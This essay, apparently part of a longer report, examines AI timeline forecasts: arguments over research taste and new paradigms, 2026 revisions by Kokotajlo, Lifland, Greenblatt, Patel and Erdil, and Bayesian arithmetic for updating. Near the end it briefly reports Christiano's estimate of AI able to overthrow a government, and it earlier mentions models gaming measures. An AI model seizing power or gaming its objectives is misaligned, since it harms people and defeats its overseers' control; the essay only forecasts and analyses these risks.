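In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Some experts in the LEAP survey had thought this would require entirely new architectures, so the result should have greatly changed their views on what current methods can do in mathematics.

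It changed their views less on originality. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, wrote that there was "very little evidence" that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields of mathematics. AI has done best at tasks such as finding counterexamples, where someone else has stated the problem and a computer can check the answer. One segment of the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Terence Tao is titled "AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper".

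Originality is also hard to test. It can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, a problem discussed in another Dwarkesh Podcast interview, with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown. Developers can't easily train a model on a reward that takes so long to arrive. The delay also makes a lack of evidence for AI originality in 2026 less informative, since some AI-generated idea could turn out to be profound without anyone having noticed yet.

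Patel answers that AI research doesn't need much originality. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory. But trying thousands of small ideas would be enormously valuable to AI companies, which want training to work better. He thinks even the transformer came partly from connecting existing ideas. By 2017 many researchers had already identified attention as a way to process long sequences in parallel, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

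Hindsight may make this combination look easier to find than it was. The parts were available for two years and nobody put them together, which suggests that choosing the right ones was difficult. The public record doesn't yet show AI finding such combinations either, since its contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun were much smaller than people's best ones. Patel may still be right about research inside AI companies, which have more compute and better models, but he is generalising from mathematics.

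One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He also noted that advances in learning methods tend to spread beyond the task they were invented for. The transformer came from research on translation, and reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple programs.

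Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is less optimistic about research taste. He thinks it improves mainly through pretraining, except in areas where developers do a lot of reinforcement learning, and that pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. In early 2026 he thought AI was at least several years from matching the taste of the best human researchers at the current rate. In November Lifland and colleagues extrapolated research taste in a straight line from the recent pace of AI progress, and concluded that AI would surpass the best human research teams by July or September 2027. Greenblatt was writing before METR published its estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Still, he and Lifland's group agree that AI lacks the research taste of the best humans, while their forecasts of when it will catch up are years apart.

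### Whether the missing part needs a new paradigm

In *Foom and Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers have not yet found. In his view, this method lets people work things out from scratch, as humanity did when it invented science and technology without training data from a more advanced species. Byrnes doubts that language models will gain this ability. He expects the first systems built on the method to look unimpressive for a while, and then to need only perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence.

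If this is right, measurements of language models are almost useless for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. They would track the wrong systems, and the right ones would improve too suddenly for anyone to fit a trend. The theory is also hard to test in advance, because it predicts that there will be little to observe until shortly before transformative AI arrives. It would be somewhat weaker if language models acquired continual learning and human-like data efficiency, since it suggests that only the new method would provide them.

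Yann LeCun also wants to replace language models, though with other neural networks. He said in March 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. He favours systems that learn to predict how the world changes, largely from video, and use those predictions to plan.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave one of the few explicit probabilities. In July 2025 he told Lex Fridman that it was about 50-50 whether scaling existing methods would be enough for AGI or something new would be needed, and that DeepMind was pursuing both scaling and new methods. In December he said that scaled-up current systems would at least be a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety of the AGI system."

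In the same July interview he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and the mixture formula shows what the two figures imply together. If existing methods had an 80% chance of producing AGI by 2030 when they are enough, the chance in the new-insight branch would have to be 20%, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the first figure were 60%, the second would be 40%. Hassabis must therefore expect any missing ideas to have a fair chance of arriving within about five years, unless he thinks that sufficient methods would be nearly certain to succeed by then. (Both of his figures are round numbers from a conversation.)

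| Forecaster | What may be missing | Probability that current methods are enough | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2025 | New ideas, possibly | About 50% | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Continual learning | None given | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Continual learning and other abilities | None given | About a decade |
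| Sutskever, November 2025 | Human-like generalisation | None given | 5 to 20 years |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Data efficiency, for now | None given | Fully automated AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | See below | None given | Median of 2040 for full automation |

### The revisions of 2026

Forecasters revised their dates several times during 2026, nearly always towards earlier ones.

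| Revision | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | 2032 | Mid 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | Mid 2030 | January 2030 |
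| Kokotajlo, November | AI that outdoes the best human research team | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| Patel, November | Superintelligence | At least the better part of a decade away | By 2030 |

These are all forecasts of when something will happen, and most concern coding or AI research. None is a revision of p.

Greenblatt had expected AI to handle software tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests if the work was easy to check and needed no new ideas, but the real factor seemed to be around 20. In his own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large programming projects. His surprise was therefore about work that needs little originality, and he saw nothing in the results to suggest that AI's judgement had caught up. He gave early 2031 as his median date for when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of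 2020. He warned that his guesses were unstable, and he had moved them later again in the week before he published them.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave similar reasons. Estimates of how long METR's time horizon was taking to double had fallen from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate. This second change lowers the requirement, as Cotra's did in 2022, and leaves open whether AI can meet the original one.

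The same team also checked progress against its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Newer data suggested 75% by July, and in August they put the figure at 70 to 90%. By then their median dates for the automated coder were about two years apart, but the 90th percentiles in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* were April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. New evidence had brought Lifland's median much closer, but he still doubted that the trend would hold.

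METR's early November report on Anthropic caused the largest revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Several simple extrapolations they then tried put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

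The extrapolations share much of their evidence because most depend on progress at Anthropic over the past year or so. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. An error in the estimated pace would affect several of the dates together.

Others drew similar conclusions from the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) noted that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) stressed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within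 a year.

Patel changed his mind a week after METR's report. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He cited the results in mathematics and how much AI companies were relying on their own systems. Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 by the end of August.

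Patel repeated his argument about continual learning eleven days later. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he no longer thinks people have to fix it. He expects AI that is good mainly at machine learning research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects the result to be generally capable in the way people are. His predicted date could therefore move from the 2030s to this decade without him becoming more confident that the methods of 2025 were enough.

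Erdil has also changed his forecast, from a later starting point. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI would take another three decades. They argued that even reasoning models lacked the intelligence of animals. In the same conversation, listed as *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they compared AI with the industrial revolution, which took changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. By November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

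Most of that disagreement is about feedback. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep getting much more out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data for long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Someone could share this doubt and still be sure that deep learning will produce AGI with enough compute. If his two figures described the same event, which they don't quite, they would imply a hazard rate of about 10% a year until 2029 and 4% a year from then until 2040. A forecaster who thinks an explosion will probably happen soon, if it happens at all, would get a similar drop.

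### How naming an ability changes the estimate

People can argue about an ability's trend once they can measure it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With the same doubling time, someone who thinks the current speed-up is only 1.2 would calculate 6.6 doublings and a date of May 2029. Within a few months, the two could check whose estimate was closer.

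Nobody could have used the memory scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 to predict when the problem would be solved, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had named the ability and tested it. Both models scored zero, which is compatible with a solution next year and with no solution for decades. A forecaster also needs a measure that shows the gap shrinking and that tracks what matters. Naam thinks the measure used in the time-horizon forecasts doesn't track what matters.

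Naming a gap can still make p easier to revise. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 gives a 60% chance that current methods are enough, a 25% chance that they can't produce continual learning, and a 15% chance that they lack something nobody has identified. If developers then get a model to learn on the job as well as a person, using only refinements of those methods, that rules out the second possibility. This raises p to 80% (0.60 / 0.75) and the chance of an unidentified gap to 20%. If developers try hard and fail, and failure was half as likely under the other two possibilities as under the second, p falls to 48%.

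A forecaster who gives the same 60% but can't say what the other 40% consists of has no reason to make either change. *For the Record*, the anonymous 2023 prediction that deep learning would not be enough for superintelligence, is an extreme case. It names no missing ability and gives no probability, so a model that learned on the job would be no reason to revise it.
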